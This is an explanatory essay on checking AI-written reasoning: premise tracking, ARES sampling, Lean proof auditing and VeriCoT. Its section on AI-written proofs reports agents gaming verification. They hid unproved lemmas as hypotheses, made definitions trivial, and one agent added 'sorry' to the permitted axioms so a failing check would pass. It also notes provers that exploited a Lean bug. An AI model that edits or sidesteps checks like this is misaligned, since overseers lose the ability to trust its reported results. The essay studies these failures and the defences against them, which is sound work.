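Annotators also disagree about true statements that a solution never justifies. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step without a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM checker placed 158 flags before the official first error early in training and 379 late in training. Some of these may be false alarms, but the soundness rule requires a checker to stop at a true, unverified premise, and doing so will lower its ProcessBench score.

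Even careful people sometimes label the same steps differently. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps in simple logic and arithmetic problems, with at least two people labelling each step. They agreed 87.3% of the time. The vast majority of disagreements were about steps that came after a first mistake, so the researchers deleted all such steps from their data.

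### Stopping at the first error

They were following an established practice in process supervision, which trains models with feedback on individual steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. People labelled the steps of each solution positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first incorrect one.

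Stopping the labels at the first error avoids the ambiguity. As long as every earlier step is right, a step that follows from them is also established, so the two meanings of "correct" agree. They differ only after the first error, where there are no labels. Lightman and colleagues gave more practical reasons for stopping there. It made feedback on steps easier to compare with feedback on answers, because the only extra information was the location of the first mistake. It also meant little extra work for labellers, since someone judging a whole solution has to find its first mistake anyway when the problem has no answer that is easy to check.

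Their checker scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. This is a sound use of conditional checks if each probability assumes the earlier steps are right, because the earlier factors account for the chance that they are wrong. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.17. Someone who looked only at the last step and reported 95% confidence in the answer would smuggle in the premise that the second step is correct, which the checker gave only a 20% chance.

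More recent verifiers still stop at the first error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had experts mark the first error in each of about 40,000 solutions, on the grounds that later steps may be valid in isolation but rest on faulty premises. This is enough to reject a solution. But if an argument has 200 steps and the third is wrong, the 197 steps after it remain unjudged, including any that don't depend on the third.

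### Listing the premises of each step

To judge those later steps, a checker needs to know what each one depends on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, attach a list of premises to every step and call the result a PARC, short for premise-augmented reasoning chain. Let s₁, …, sₜ be the steps, and let Pᵢ be the premises of sᵢ, chosen from the steps before it. F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) is 1 if sᵢ can be verified from Pᵢ, and 0 if it can't. The list must meet two conditions:

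- **Verifiability:** F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, so the listed premises are enough.
- **Minimality:** F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ, so none of them is superfluous.

The procedure has three stages:

1. For each step, a language model reads the problem and the solution so far, and lists the step's premises.
2. The model looks for mathematical errors in the step by itself, then for logical errors with only the listed premises in view. Mukherjee and colleagues call both kinds native errors.
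3. A program follows the links and finds steps that passed both checks but have an incorrect premise. It marks them as accumulation errors.

Mukherjee and colleagues hide the rest of the solution in the second stage because irrelevant text makes models worse at word problems. They also tried finding premises by asking about one pair of steps at a time. This takes far more questions, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of steps. On correct solutions to school word problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the true premises this way, up from 94%. But 75% of the premises it listed were right, down from 89%, partly because it often listed indirect dependencies as direct ones.

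The minimality condition causes a problem when a step has more than one source of support. In the earlier example of the customer list with two backups, "the list survived" follows from "the first backup is intact" and also from "the second backup is intact". A minimal list of premises can contain either one but not both. If it contains the first premise and the first backup turns out to be damaged, the program will mark the conclusion as an accumulation error, although the second backup still supports it.

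### How far the mark has to travel

Accumulation errors must also count as incorrect premises. Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 eggs, sells 30 eggs, and packs the rest in bags of 6. A model working out how many bags the shop fills makes one mistake, in the first multiplication.

| Step | Premise | Error of its own? | Label if only native errors count as incorrect | Label if the mark passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
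| 1. 12 × 8 = 90 eggs | The problem | Yes | Native error | Native error |
| 2. 90 − 30 = 60 eggs left | Step 1 | No | Accumulation error | Accumulation error |
| 3. 60 ÷ 6 = 10 bags | Step 2 | No | **Correct** | Accumulation error |

Step 3 doesn't use step 1 directly. If the program checks a step's premises only for native errors, it finds none in step 2 and approves the wrong final answer. The correct answer is 11 bags. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, define a step as correct only if its premises are correct too. A program that checks the steps in order and treats every marked step as incorrect will mark step 2, and then step 3 because it relies on step 2.

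A step marked as an accumulation error isn't always false. If the model had also written 90 − 30 = 66, its two mistakes would have cancelled and the answer would have been right. The mark means the argument no longer supports the step, so someone has to find other support for it or withdraw the step.

### What tracing found

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and for each collection they took 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. GPT-4o also inserted errors into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five.

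The larger models tested found most premises. Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%, depending on the collection. These are good results for single links, but one missing link anywhere in a chain can stop the mark. If each link independently has a 95% chance of being recorded, a ten-link chain has only about a 60% chance of being complete.

The table shows how often two models correctly labeled the steps in wrong solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In the baseline, each model saw the whole solution up to that step and chose a label directly.

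| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, baseline | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The improvement on accumulation errors is large, but it comes with more false alarms, especially on harder problems. In fully correct solutions to competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%.

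Replacing the models' own premises with o1-preview's didn't help with accumulation errors, where the figures were 55.6% and 41.8%, so finding premises was not the main obstacle. A more likely obstacle is that the models miss original mistakes. GPT-4o missed 45% of them, and the program can pass on a mark only if the model has caught the original mistake.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The baseline had the model answer a single question with four options, while the new method asked it separate questions and used a program to identify accumulation errors. Part of the gain may come from splitting up the task this way rather than from hiding irrelevant steps. A test that kept the separate questions and the program but showed the model the whole solution would measure how much of the gain comes from the split.

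There is other evidence that models judge single inferences differently from whole arguments. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models wrote logic proofs and also judged individual inferences. Proofs with an error were consistent with the model's own separate judgements only 14% of the time for Gemini 3.1 and 38% for GPT-5.2. These models often relied on an inference in a proof but rejected it when asked about it separately.

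### Tracing longer arguments

Models now write much longer and messier traces than the solutions in PERL. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to find premises in 13 such traces, using Mukherjee and colleagues' prompting approach. Their system, ReasonDiag, also looks up factual claims on the web and tests inferences with a logic solver. Ten annotators labelled the 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim. ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right.

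The researchers accepted the false alarms because a person reviews the flags, and a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check. The logic solver also adds flags by design, because it rejects any step with a small leap or unstated assumption. Some of these flags may mark real gaps that the annotators considered too obvious to count as errors.

Two of the people who tried ReasonDiag found patterns that step labels would have hidden. One examined a trace about baseball statistics from 1977, in which the model introduced some figures with phrases like "I'm not sure", then dropped the hedge in later steps and used the figures as confirmed facts without having looked anything up. The other found errors that almost no later steps depended on, because the model had noticed the impossible results and recomputed them. Labeling every step after the first error as wrong would have mislabeled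 those corrections.

### Checking only against accepted claims

A claim can also be doubtful without being clearly wrong, and PARC's labels don't cover this case. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, combines tracing with probabilities. It checks each step only against claims it has already accepted, and accepts a doubtful claim some of the time, in proportion to how well the earlier claims support it.

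The argument starts with base claims C₁, …, Cₙ, followed by derived claims Cₙ₊₁, …, Cₙ₊ₘ. For each claim, αᵢ is 1 if ARES keeps it as a premise and 0 if ARES drops it. Base claim i comes with a probability pᵢ of being sound, so the probability of a particular combination of kept and dropped base claims is

Pr[α₁, …, αₙ] = ∏ pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

The published equation also has αᵢ as the second exponent. This is a misprint, because a dropped claim would then contribute a factor of 1 regardless of its probability.

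Let E be the probability, according to a language model, that the kept claims entail the next one. Each combination then splits in two. The version that keeps the new claim has probability Pr[α] × E, and the version that drops it has probability Pr[α] × (1 − E). The score of the k-th derived claim is its average support over all combinations of the claims before it:

τₖ = Σ Pr[α] × E(claims kept in α, Cₙ₊ₖ).

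With n + k − 1 earlier claims, the sum has 2^(n+k−1) terms, so ARES estimates it by sampling. In each run it draws the base claims according to their probabilities and goes through the derived claims in order. It asks the model how well the kept claims support each one, then keeps or drops the claim at random with that probability. The score is the average support over N runs. If

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

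then with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates are within ε of the true scores. For ten steps, with δ and ε both 0.1, this means 265 runs. A chain of 1,000 steps needs only 496, because the length appears inside a logarithm, though each run is longer. The actual number of model queries was between 3% and 31% of the theoretical maximum, since many runs ask about the same claim with the same premises.

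The bound covers only sampling error. If the language model always accepts a certain fallacy, more runs will only measure that mistake more precisely.

Sampling solves the problem with the two backups because, in runs where ARES drops the claim about the first backup, the claim about the second can still support the conclusion. Sampling also accounts for shared premises, since two later claims that depend on the same doubtful premise both lose it in the same runs. Multiplying their separate probabilities would treat them as independent.

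### Claims 5 to 8

You et al. illustrate this with an artificial puzzle. The base claims are the fact "I have D8" and a shuffled list of rules, such as "from VD, derive H3". A solution starts at D8 and applies one rule per step. The first four steps correctly reach VD. The table shows the next four claims, with their scores from ARES and from a method that trusts every earlier step.

| Claim | Is the rule on the list? | Trusting every earlier step | ARES | Sound? |
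|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. From VD, derive H3 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 6. From H3, derive AZ | Yes | 1.00 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 7. From AZ, derive SG | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| 8. From SG, derive C6 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |

Both methods catch claim 7, which uses a rule that doesn't exist. Claim 8 uses a real rule but needs SG, which only claim 7 provides. The method that assumes earlier steps are correct keeps SG as a premise and gives claim 8 the maximum score. ARES drops claim 7 in every run, so SG is never available to support claim 8.

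Claims 5 and 6 are sound but score below 1. One likely reason is that the experiments kept each base claim with a probability of 95%. Claim 5 depends on the starting fact and five rules, and all six are present in 74% of runs. The 95% setting was meant to avoid overloading the model with premises, not to estimate how many rules were true. In a later test, a setting of 100% generally worked better.

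### Where the advantage disappears

ARES scored 0.903 with the small model GPT-4o-mini on ClaimTrees, a dataset of such puzzles, while a method that trusted all earlier steps scored 0.491. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a checker catches errors without raising false alarms. ARES stayed at 0.89 or above on chains of up to 50 steps, where the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

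You et al. built ClaimTrees to contain many inherited errors, so ARES was likely to do well on it. On PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematics solutions with inserted errors, ARES scored 0.640, almost the same as the 0.643 scored by a model that read the whole solution and judged every step. A method that trusted all earlier steps scored 0.596, but with a different small model it scored 0.641 and ARES scored 0.636.

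The explanation from You and colleagues is that natural datasets contain few inherited errors and that annotators don't always mark them. The second reason brings back the ambiguity about what "correct" means. If an annotator labels a step correct because it follows from the previous line, a checker that rejects it for resting on an earlier mistake loses points.

A different test on PRMBench doesn't depend on those labels. Each checker scored an original solution and a spoiled version of it, then picked the one whose last step scored higher. ARES picked the original in 66% of pairs, compared with 24% for the method that trusts all earlier steps. The last step of a spoiled solution often follows from the step before it, so its score says little about the whole solution unless it also reflects whether the earlier steps were sound. When the checkers compared the average score of all steps instead,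 the method that trusts earlier steps did slightly better than ARES, with 79% against 73%.

### Premises that have no entry

PARC looks for premises only among the earlier steps. Suppose a model argues that binary search finds an item in a sorted list, so the lookup function always finds the right position, so it always returns the right record. No earlier step claims that the callers' lists are sorted. On a strict reading, the second step has no valid list of premises, because the earlier steps aren't enough to verify it. In practice, the model will list the first step as the second step's premise. A strict judge may then reject the second step as a logical error, but this doesn't identify the missing premise, so nobody knows to check the callers next. A less strict judge supplies the missing premise from memory and approves the step, as Lewis's rule of accommodation would predict.

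More recent extraction methods have the same limit, partly on purpose. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4 Pro to draw the links between steps, and its instructions again require a minimal list and forbid the model to invent steps or intermediate facts. This is sensible if the aim is to describe what an argument contains, because a model that invents premises could repair a bad argument. But verifying the argument also requires knowing what it lacks, and some systems use a logic solver to suggest the missing premise.

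Comparing several arguments may not reveal the gap either. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a system that has a model solve a problem many times, keeps the steps that many solutions share, and filters out the rare ones. This removes errors that occur in only a few solutions, but if every solution relies on the lists being sorted without stating it, there is no step to filter out.

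ARES doesn't record unstated premises either, and it treats its base claims as already validated. It can't score the parts of a claim separately, so a sentence that combines a true statement with an unchecked one gets a single score. It also has no separate category for suppositions. In a proof by contradiction, nothing supports the line "√2 = a/b", which is assumed only so that it can be refuted. A checker that followed the ARES rule literally would drop that line and then reject every step that relies on it.

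All these methods trace the written argument, which may differ from the process that produced it. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explicitly treats its map of the reasoning as an output to be checked, not a picture of the model's hidden reasoning. Whether a conclusion has support depends on the written argument, but that argument can't show whether the model believed its own premises.

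### What a premise record should contain

A record that covers these gaps needs an entry for every premise, including any that weren't steps in the argument. Each entry needs to state the premise's exact wording, where someone checked it, the conditions under which the check holds, and where the argument uses it.

Exact wording guards against premises that change after the check. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which fact-checks reviews of scientific papers, instructs a model to rewrite each review comment as one to five premises, each a single declarative sentence that makes sense by itself. Vague words like "sufficient" may appear only in premises labelled as opinion. If the reviewer asked a question, the model records only what the question presupposes. For the lookup function, "The lists are sorted" would be a poor entry because it doesn't specify which lists or which order. "Every list that a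 caller passes is in ascending numerical order" specifies both, so it excludes a list in text order.

The second part of an entry identifies the check, including the question, the answer, the evidence and the version of whatever the judge examined. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, every node of the map holds a subquestion, its answer and references to the supporting paragraphs. The entry should record if nobody has checked the premise or, if the premise is a base claim, who vouches for it.

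Conditions follow a simple rule. A premise that nobody has checked is its own condition. A checked premise has whatever conditions the check had, and a derived step inherits the conditions of all its premises. A condition goes away only when somebody verifies it, or when an argument such as a proof by cases makes it unnecessary. For the lookup function, after the judge's two original answers, the record looks like this:

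| | Exact wording | Where checked | Conditions | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a list in ascending numerical order that contains the requested number, the search finds that number's position | Judge's first answer | None | 4 |
| 2 | Every list that a caller passes is in ascending numerical order | Nowhere | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Every requested number is in the caller's list | Declared base claim, from the specification | None | 4 |
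| 4 | For every request, the search finds the right position | Follows from 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | Given the right position, the function returns the record that belongs to it | Judge's second answer | None | 6 |
| 6 | For every request, the function returns the right record | Follows from 4 and 5 | 2 | Final claim |

Anyone who reports row 6 as verified has to ignore its fourth column. When someone discovers the list 2, 9, 5, 14, 20, row 2 fails. Its last column leads to row 4, which leads to row 6, so both have to be withdrawn. Rows 1, 3 and 5 are unaffected, so nobody has to repeat the judge's work on them.

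Suppose a programmer then fixes the bad caller, and the judge confirms that all lists are in order provided the import script has run. Row 2 now has a check, and "the import script has run" replaces the old condition in rows 2, 4 and 6. The entry has to include the version because, if another team adds a new caller a month later, the check no longer covers every caller and row 2 is open again.

A program could pass the conditions down the table, but somebody has to create the rows. Row 2 is easy, because the judge's first question began "given that the lists are sorted", and a record-keeper can copy each such phrase into its own row. Row 3 is harder, because the question presupposed it without stating it. One way to find it is to show someone rows 1 and 2 and ask whether row 4 follows from them alone. Anyone who thinks of a request for a customer not on the list will say no.

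## The view that formal logic should hold the assumptions

Someone who fills in the conditions of each premise by hand can forget one. Logicians long ago dealt with this problem in their own proofs by using fixed rules that determine which assumptions each line depends on and when an assumption can be dropped. On this view, a computer should apply such rules to arguments about AI systems, so that no person or model has to remember which premises the argument still depends on.

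### Every line carries its assumptions

Gerhard Gentzen presented natural deduction in 1934. It is a style of proof in which one may assume anything at any point and reason from there, so someone has to keep track of which lines rest on which assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*, a 1957 textbook by Patrick Suppes was apparently the first to use an easy notation for this. Suppes numbered the lines and gave each one a set of numbers, which identify the assumptions it depends on. His rules are short:

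- An assumption depends on itself.
- A line that follows directly from earlier lines depends on everything they depend on.
- A few special rules end a supposition and remove its number from the set, but they also change the claim. For example, if B depends on the supposition A, one may conclude "if A, then B", which no longer depends on A.

For the lookup function, let S be the claim that every caller passes a sorted list, P that every search finds the right position, and R that the function always returns the right record. An arrow means "if … then".

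| Depends on | Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | S → P | Judge's answer about the search |
| 2 | 2 | P → R | Judge's answer about the record |
| 3 | 3 | S | Supposition |
| 1, 3 | 4 | P | From 1 and 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | R | From 2 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | S → R | From 5, ending the supposition in 3 |

No rule leads from line 5 to an R that depends only on 1 and 2. Line 6 no longer depends on 3, but its claim now includes S. When the other special rules remove a supposition, the result still reflects it. A proof by contradiction concludes that the supposition is false, and a proof by cases still depends on the claim that no case is missing.

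The judge can verify S by confirming that the import script has run and that it sorts every list. S follows from those two claims, so R then depends on them instead of S, as well as on lines 1 and 2.

The rules themselves can be wrong. Some textbooks let a proof go from "something has this property" to a named example, and from a named example to "everything has this property". Without restrictions, these rules would turn "some caller passes a sorted list" into "every caller passes a sorted list" in two steps. The Encyclopedia notes that Irving Copi's 1954 textbook misstated the restrictions in different ways over several editions. Such a mistake affects every proof that uses the rule, but people can look for it without reading any of the proofs.

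### Components that rely on each other

Software engineers face the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can verify a big program all at once. In the early 1980s Cliff Jones worked out how to verify programs separately when they run at the same time and change the same data. Each program has a rely condition, which describes what the others may do to the data, and a guarantee condition, which limits what it may do itself. A proof about one program is a conditional check, showing that the program keeps its guarantee as long as its rely condition holds. Someone must then discharge the remaining obligation by proving that the other programs' guarantees are strong enough to make the rely condition true. This general approach is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

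Suppose the website and the billing program take turns adding customer numbers to a shared list. Each uses binary search to find the place for a new number and inserts it there. This keeps a sorted list sorted, but if the list is already out of order, the new number may go in the wrong place. Each program's guarantee that it keeps the list sorted therefore assumes that the other program has done so too.

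This resembles the circle between the customer file and its working copy, but here the reasoning is sound because of the order of events. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy, who studied processes that exchange messages, used specifications in which a guarantee has to hold for one step longer than its assumption. In the example, if the list has been sorted up to some insertion, it is still sorted after that insertion. Suppose the list did get out of order. One of the two programs must have made the first insertion that caused this. The list had been sorted until then, so that program broke its guarantee even though its assumption held, which contradicts the proof about that program.

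The argument also needs the premises that the list was sorted at the start and that no other program writes to it. If the import script also writes to the list, that script needs its own guarantee.

Circular promises that something will eventually happen are not safe in this way. Suppose billing and the website each wait for the other to insert a customer first. If either eventually inserts one, the other will too, but both wait forever. There is no first moment at which either breaks its promise, because a program that hasn't acted yet might still act later. In the 1990s Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport gave conditions under which circular assumptions are sound for claims that something bad never happens, and showed that the same reasoning can fail for claims that something good eventually will. Promises about a single moment can also fail, because both sides may break them at the same time.

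### What Lean records

Lean, the software that checked Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, applies rules of this kind mechanically. The derivation for the lookup function takes three lines:

```lean
theorem records_right (S P R : Prop)
    (h1 : S → P) (h2 : P → R) (h3 : S) : R :=
  h2 (h1 h3)
```

The claims labelled h1, h2 and h3 are hypotheses, R is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof. If someone deletes h3 from the statement, Lean rejects the proof.

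Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a theorem can have check marks next to it in the editor even if it relies on a lemma that uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and an unfinished proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`. Any entry other than Lean's three standard axioms is an extra assumption that someone has added. The reference's *Axioms* explains that Lean tracks these dependencies automatically so that people can audit them.

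But the list of axioms doesn't include hypotheses. Lean reports that `records_right` depends on no axioms, although nobody has shown that the lists are sorted. The report is correct because sortedness is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement. A reader told only that Lean verified the theorem and found no extra axioms may think that R is proved.

| How the premise gets in | Does the axiom list reveal it? | What else reveals it |
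|---|---|---|
| A lemma "every list is sorted", with `sorry` as its proof | Yes, as `sorryAx` | A warning where the lemma appears |
| An added axiom "every list is sorted" | Yes, by name | Searching the code for axioms |
| A hypothesis "every list is sorted" | No | Reading the theorem's statement |
| A definition that makes every list count as sorted | No | Reading the definition |
| Hypotheses that contradict each other | No | Testing whether they prove anything at all |

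Hypotheses do no harm if everyone can see them. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) states one condition in its title. It also reports that an AI system, AxiomProver, proved the results in Lean by assuming a proposition from an earlier paper. *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves part of a conjecture about highly symmetric curved spaces. Its partial Lean version takes up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses. People still have to check that each published result is correct and that the Lean hypothesis matches it.

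*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), another paper with AI-written proofs, reports that its Lean development uses only the standard axioms. It also reports that some formal deductions take cited results as hypotheses, which readers need to know as well.

### Missing premises in AI-written proofs

An AI system that can't prove a lemma can get its file to compile by assuming the lemma. The best-documented examples are in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote a Lean proof of a theorem about questioning two parties who share quantum entanglement. The finished library took 63 days, has 126,367 lines, and contains no `sorry`.

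On 29 April 2026, 114 of the project's 283 target statements were not yet fully formalised, although the project seemed nearly finished because only the main theorem still had a `sorry`. Agents had assumed that difficult constructions existed instead of building them, which left whoever used the result to prove each construction.

The proof of one lemma had to construct a quantum measurement with certain properties. An early version took a package of assumptions as a hypothesis, and one of these assumptions supplied the lemma's conclusion. The proof extracted the conclusion from the package and did not use a hypothesis that the real argument needs. Lean accepted this proof, but the later steps could not supply the package. When the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of `sorry` placeholders rose from one to as many as ten because it now included work that the hypotheses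 had hidden.

Agents also assumed an inequality that is not true in general. In one simple case it reduces to 1 ≤ ½, so no later step could have discharged it.

Agents also took shortcuts in the definitions. The original paper shows that two descriptions of a matrix are equal, but an agent defined one description as the other, so there was nothing left to prove. Reviewers didn't catch this for 29 days. Another agent defined a set of leftover terms as zero. The terms then added up to zero, as the proof required, but no longer measured the variation that a later step needed.

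Lu and colleagues built automatic checks as these problems came up. One audits the axioms behind the main results, and another compares each hypothesis with the theorem's conclusion and flags close matches. A third searches for words such as "Bridge" and "Package", which agents often used in the names of unproved assumptions. Lu and colleagues later ran the final version of this name check on older snapshots of the project, and it flagged 63 statements in the snapshot from 6 May. On 11 May the check began to block new code, and all the flags disappeared that day. An agent could remove a flag by renaming an assumption without proving it, so the drop is weak evidence that the assumptions were proved.

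The checks also needed protection. On 20 May an agent added `sorry` to the list of permitted axioms so that a failing check would pass. An audit found the change 14 minutes later, and it never reached the main version. Lu and colleagues found no other case like it. They also relied heavily on review, and an author of the original theorem compared the final statement with the published one.

Formalisation also exposed missing premises in the human proof. The published argument uses an inequality "because m ≥ 2", but its induction starts at m = 1, where the inequality fails because 4.04 is greater than 4. The paper's conditions also allowed a sampling number to be zero in a special case in which the theorem is false. The agents fixed both problems. People had read this proof carefully because an earlier version of this line of work had contained a serious gap.

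Other projects have had more basic failures. In *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 paper on checking the novelty of mathematical results, the first run produced five empty Lean files, and an empty file compiles without errors. After the researchers added a guard against this, the system defined a congruent number, a term from number theory, as `True`. After another fix, the definition was correct but the theorem was missing.

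Contradictory hypotheses are harder to notice, because each can look reasonable on its own. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI formalisation of a formula about the zeros of Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A back-translation into ordinary language seemed faithful, but the hypotheses could not all be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem established nothing about the zeros. The system now replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary, unspecified claim and tests whether the proof still compiles, which would show that the proof didn't depend on the original conclusion.

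Benchmarks for AI provers have similar flaws. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. Many of the problems appear in several versions, so these numbers are not error rates.

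### Tools that compare the proof with the claim

The Lean guide distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. This is a sensible precaution even if an AI prover has no intention to deceive, because training that rewards every proof that passes also rewards proofs that pass because of a bug. In 2025 Lean users found such proofs among the results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three, which exploited a bug that let an unfinished proof through without the usual warning.

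Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, argued that the Lean community wasn't ready for claims of this kind. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) wrote that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. In the same discussion, Niels Voss pointed out that listing the axioms would have caught the DeepSeek proofs. He also recalled that listing the axioms didn't catch a 2023 proof of a false statement, because its author had added the proof to Lean's memory without the normal check. That case seems to have inspired lean4checker, a tool that rechecks stored proofs with Lean's core checker.

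The strictest tool in the Lean guide is *Comparator*. Someone the reader trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. The tool builds the proposed proof in an isolated environment, checks it again outside that environment, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement. If an AI system has added the hypothesis that every list is sorted, the tool rejects the proof because the statements differ. *Comparator* can also run a second, independently written checker, in case the main one has a bug. *AXLE* (2026) offers a faster service that rejects `sorry`, extra axioms and altered statements. It doesn't recheck everything from scratch, so a proof that tampers with Lean's memory could still get past it.

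None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement is the right one. If that statement includes a false hypothesis or a bad definition, comparator will accept a proof that relies on it.

### VeriCoT and the premises it adds

Lean proofs normally start from precise mathematical statements, but the arguments that judges review are mostly in ordinary language. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, translate a model's reasoning into formal logic one step at a time. If a step doesn't follow from what came before, their system, VeriCoT, looks for the premises that would make it follow:

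1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it fails repeatedly, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
2. A logic solver tests whether the formula contradicts the claims accepted so far. If it does, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. If the formula already follows from those claims, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the source text or from common sense. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the accepted claims, and the solver tests whether the step follows from the rest. If it still doesn't, VeriCoT marks the step as ungrounded.

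Suppose a model concludes that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 because he was born in 2005. This doesn't follow until the model adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. VeriCoT lists this among the premises a reader has to accept. In a puzzle about animals, it also caught a premise hidden in a longer sentence. A model had written that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist", but nothing in the puzzle supported the second part.

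Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A chain of reasoning passed only if every step did.

| Test | Chains that passed | Passed in a variant that adds no premises | Correct answers among passed chains | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
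| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The low figures for the variant suggest that very few chains state everything they need. Passing is clearly a good sign on the logic puzzles. The evidence from the other tests is weaker. Only about 86 biomedical chains and 56 tax-law chains passed, so the differences of three and seven points could be due to chance.

When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and let it revise its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%. But overall accuracy changed by less than two points on each test, so the revisions mainly made the reasoning easier to verify. In one tax-law example, the model wrote that "there might be jurisdictional implications". The logic that VeriCoT uses can't express "might", so VeriCoT couldn't translate the step. The model deleted it, and the chain passed. Feng and colleagues consider the step unnecessary.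 But deleting it didn't resolve the doubt, and the argument may now rely on the unstated premise that no jurisdictional exception applies.

### Where an added premise gets its support

A premise can be consistent with everything established so far and still be false. Suppose a model's argument is that binary search works on sorted lists, so the lookup function always finds the right position. VeriCoT would find that this doesn't follow, and the model might supply the premise that every caller passes a sorted list. If the context doesn't include the caller that passes an unsorted one, the premise contradicts nothing, and the solver confirms that the step now follows. This is better than tracing only the written steps, because the missing premise is now listed, but nobody has yet checked whether it is true.

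Feng and colleagues recognise this problem and note that their system could list "the sky is purple" as a premise. They therefore added an optional step in which another language model checks each premise. Premises taken from the source text must be supported by it, while common-sense premises need only be acceptable in the context. Between 87% and 96% of the premises from source texts passed, depending on the test, as did between 84% and 93% of the common-sense ones.

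These figures measure how often the judging model approved a single premise, not how often the premise was true. An argument depends on all of its premises. The animal puzzle used five premises from the text and three from common sense. At the approval rates for that test, the model would approve all eight only 62% of the time if its verdicts were independent.

A premise can also have support in a source and still be false, as when the documentation wrongly states that callers pass sorted lists. A common-sense check may help even less, since a judge could reasonably expect programmers to sort a list before using binary search. Someone following the soundness rule would have to treat each premise that VeriCoT adds as an open obligation until a person or a test has checked the callers.

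The translation into logic is another premise. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that an encoding can turn "greater than" into "less than" and still get the same verdict from the solver. For the lookup function, a model could translate "sorted" with one symbol for both text order and number order, and the solver would then correctly derive a false conclusion. Feng and colleagues say that their proofs cover only the translated argument and can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

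### Judgements that resist formalisation

The main objection to this approach is that formal logic can't express much of what people need to judge, such as whether an experiment was well designed, an explanation is misleading or a research plan is promising. Even the claim "the function returns the right record" may depend on which record a customer would consider right. Limiting oversight to formal arguments would exclude most of the questions people need help with.

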